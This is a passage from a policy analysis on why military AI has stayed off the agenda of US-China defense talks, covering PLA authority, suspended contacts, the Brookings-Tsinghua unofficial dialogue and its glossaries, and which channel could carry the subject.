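If this explanation is right, AI should be absent from the defense talks after November 2023, and military uses of AI should come up in civilian talks instead. The record mostly fits. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the Geneva meeting of May 2024 as focused on military applications. Neither government's account goes nearly that far, so the article may overstate how much time the subject took. The article also describes a mismatch at the meeting between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials.

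The PLA refused to discuss AI before any president had assigned the subject to anyone, so the assignment can't explain those earlier refusals. There were also long periods without civilian talks on AI. China raised AI as a general area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but no further discussions had followed by May 2026, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026). Defense officials at the December 2025 policy talks therefore had no active AI dialogue to leave the subject to, yet the U.S. Department of War didn't mention AI in its readout.

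### Authority and time

The Office for International Military Cooperation has no authority over the PLA's weapons programs, which may explain the absence of AI from the talks. This explanation is inferred from the PLA's structure, not from testimony. If it is right, PLA delegates should be willing to hear questions about new weapons but unable to answer them.

Michael Chase, who led the American side in the 2024 policy talks, described something similar in discussions of nuclear weapons. At the CSIS event with Ratner, he said Chinese officials repeated that their policy hadn't changed and that they kept only the forces they needed. When Americans asked why those needs had grown so much, the officials usually didn't answer. Delegates would behave this way if they lacked authority or if they were under orders to reveal nothing.

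The mismatch in authority probably limits what the two sides can agree on more than what they can discuss. A liaison officer who doesn't control a drone program can still listen to a presentation about drones and report it to Beijing, so lack of authority doesn't explain why the PLA kept AI off the agenda altogether.

Another possibility is that repeated suspensions left time only for restoring contact and dealing with recent incidents. The strongest evidence is that the senior US official, speaking to the Navy Times, estimated that scheduling took up a quarter of the January 2024 policy talks. Chase described the relationship as largely about keeping lines of communication open and clearing up misperceptions, and said that senior meetings were hard to schedule and keep on the calendar.

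But the January delegations also discussed Ukraine and North Korea. By the end of 2024, the two militaries had held working-level discussions on translation and terminology, so that each would understand the other's policy documents. The defense talks could therefore take up new subjects, and the terminology discussions could easily have included a few AI terms.

The suspensions certainly left less time for talks, but they don't explain why other subjects came before AI. If lack of time were the main obstacle, AI should have come up once contacts became regular. Robson reported that Alvaro Smith, who leads the policy talks for the Pentagon, was already praising the state of military communication in July 2026. The crisis communications group met in Washington in early November 2026 and the maritime officers met in Shanghai later that month, but no public account of either meeting mentions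 AI.

### What officials may have left out

AI may also have come up without appearing in the readouts. Allen wrote in the CSIS article, for example, that the Pentagon's requests and the PLA's refusals were unclassified, as is nearly everything that Americans say to China in formal channels. Even so, the US government had never acknowledged them before he disclosed them.

Chase also mentioned discussions on terminology, which are hard to find in the official summaries, and "a couple of exchanges" between the Indo-Pacific commander and the head of China's Southern Theater Command. The two governments seem to have announced only one call between the commanders. The second exchange may have been a brief conversation at a conference, but the public list of contacts is evidently incomplete.

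But if the two militaries had discussed AI at length, former officials would probably have mentioned it. Ratner and Chase had a good opportunity at that event in December 2024, a month after Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on human control of nuclear weapons. They discussed intercepts, crisis communication, nuclear forces, space and cyber, but did not mention AI in the military talks. Nobody asked them about it directly, so their silence isn't conclusive, but it is more consistent with a passing mention or another refused request than with regular discussion.

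Congress may have better information. As passed in 1999, section 1201 required a yearly report summarizing the topics discussed with the PLA and the questions Chinese participants asked. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense act for fiscal year 2010 required the Pentagon to cover military contacts in its annual report on China's military power. If the Pentagon still compiles topic-by-topic summaries, they could show whether anyone raised AI.

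### Seven years of unofficial talks

American and Chinese experts have discussed military AI in detail outside government. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026).

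Members of both teams described the work in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). Colin Kahl, who had been the Pentagon's top policy official under Biden, led the American delegation. Chris Meserole, an AI policy specialist, helped start the dialogue, and Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed its war games. The Chinese participants included Xiao Qian and Dong Ting of the Tsinghua center and Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar. Xiao said that nearly 30 Chinese experts had contributed in some way.

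The participants worked privately for the first few years. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how it understood AI and on the ways AI can fail. Meserole thought the memos on failures were among the most useful, because a military that believes its rival doesn't understand the dangers may be tempted to neglect safety too.

The teams then moved to hypothetical crises. Schneider wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon caused an accident, but he did not specify whether the weapon was American or Chinese. Neither team had to defend its own country, so both could work out how to stop the fighting from spreading. At some meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same side. The scenarios also covered disinformation and the use of AI in nuclear crises.

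Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes several shared positions the two teams had reached by April 2024. They agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. They also agreed that humans should make the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

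Biden and Xi adopted the nuclear principle seven months later, and Kahl said he was proud of the connection. The dialogue may have helped by showing each government what the other could accept. But American officials had been pursuing the same commitment through their own channels for at least a year, so it's hard to know how much difference the experts made.

The teams also compiled two parallel glossaries. Each side defined the terms for itself, so that readers could compare the definitions without the experts having to agree on one. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) contains the American version, which gained nine terms in March 2025 and another in January 2026. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that at the February 2025 round in Munich, the teams proposed 20 terms related to risk and each defined nine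 of them.

Some entries address questions that the governments have left open. Bessent described a vague understanding that humans should be involved in major military decisions. The American glossary's definition of "meaningful human control" is stricter. Operators must be properly trained, make informed, conscious decisions, and know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful. The weapon's designers must also have tested it. An officer who approves a target every 36 seconds would probably not meet these requirements.

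Another entry defines an "out of control AI-powered military crisis" in two ways. A technical failure might set off a chain of events that governments can't quickly stop. Or a government might use an AI-powered weapon, perhaps by accident, when neither side can tell which actions will escalate the crisis or whether the other side means to. Two militaries could discuss either case without revealing how their weapons work.

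An official agenda could start with the same three steps: comparing definitions, exchanging short papers on how military AI can fail, and working through a hypothetical accident in which nobody knows whose drone was at fault. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has argued that unofficial dialogues should inform official ones. According to DefenseScoop (2024), he considered autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command too serious for governments to ignore the work done in unofficial dialogues.

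The dialogue is weaker evidence that the PLA would accept such an agenda. Schneider said that nobody on the panel or in the dialogue could speak for either military. She also said that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the Americans were still waiting for China to publish comparable ones. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, another American participant, said that one advantage of such talks is that governments have "total deniability". Chinese experts may have spoken freely for that reason. Xiao thought that the governments might not be ready to discuss the subject directly, and that scholars should do the preparatory work.

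### Which channel should carry military AI

The main argument for using the defense channels is that the militaries control the weapons. Allen points out that the PLA belongs to the Communist Party, not the government, so diplomats from China's foreign ministry have trouble speaking for it with authority. Treasury officials are also poorly placed to explain how an American drone will respond to an approaching destroyer.

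The most specific proposal came from Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler, who suggested in the CNAS article that Trump and Xi endorse general principles and order participants in the revived military talks to work out the details. Experts could define what human control means in nuclear operations, then move on to conventional weapons. They could also discuss what should happen if an AI system launches a cyberattack on the wrong target or two countries' autonomous ships collide. Stokes and Remler acknowledged that China had a poor record of keeping agreements, including a 2015 deal on cybersecurity, but argued that Americans could negotiate confidently because the United States already had a published policy.

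The main argument against including AI in the defense talks is that China often cuts military contacts during political disputes. Chase said the PLA still insists that the "atmosphere" must be right before senior officials can meet. If the AI talks had been part of the defense policy talks that Beijing cancelled in August 2022, they would have ended too. But the arms control consultations also stopped over Taiwan, even though diplomats ran them.

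Civilian officials can also cover more subjects than defense officials can. Much of what worries both governments, such as hackers or terrorists using commercial AI models, has little to do with the PLA. Ryan Hass, a former White House official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, said in 2026 that cyber threats and attacks on critical infrastructure seemed the most pressing subjects. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said at the event covered by China Daily that arms control was the wrong framework for AI governance at this stage. He thought the two sides lacked the data for arms control and would do better with standards and guidelines.

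Recent history weakens the argument that civilian talks are safer. Hass called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations. Officials did not hold another dedicated session on AI for 28 months. In that time, the two militaries held two rounds of policy talks and four rounds of maritime talks. Chase also found that China was less likely to cancel working-level exchanges than senior ones, though in 2022 it cancelled both kinds.

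The two governments could use two channels. Civilian officials could keep running the AI dialogue and invite officers when weapons are on the agenda, while the maritime talks could add encounters with drones. If one channel broke down, the other could continue. But each group might assume the other was handling the hard questions. The PLA might also cite the civilian dialogue as a reason not to discuss AI with the US military, though Xi could prevent that by telling the PLA to take part.
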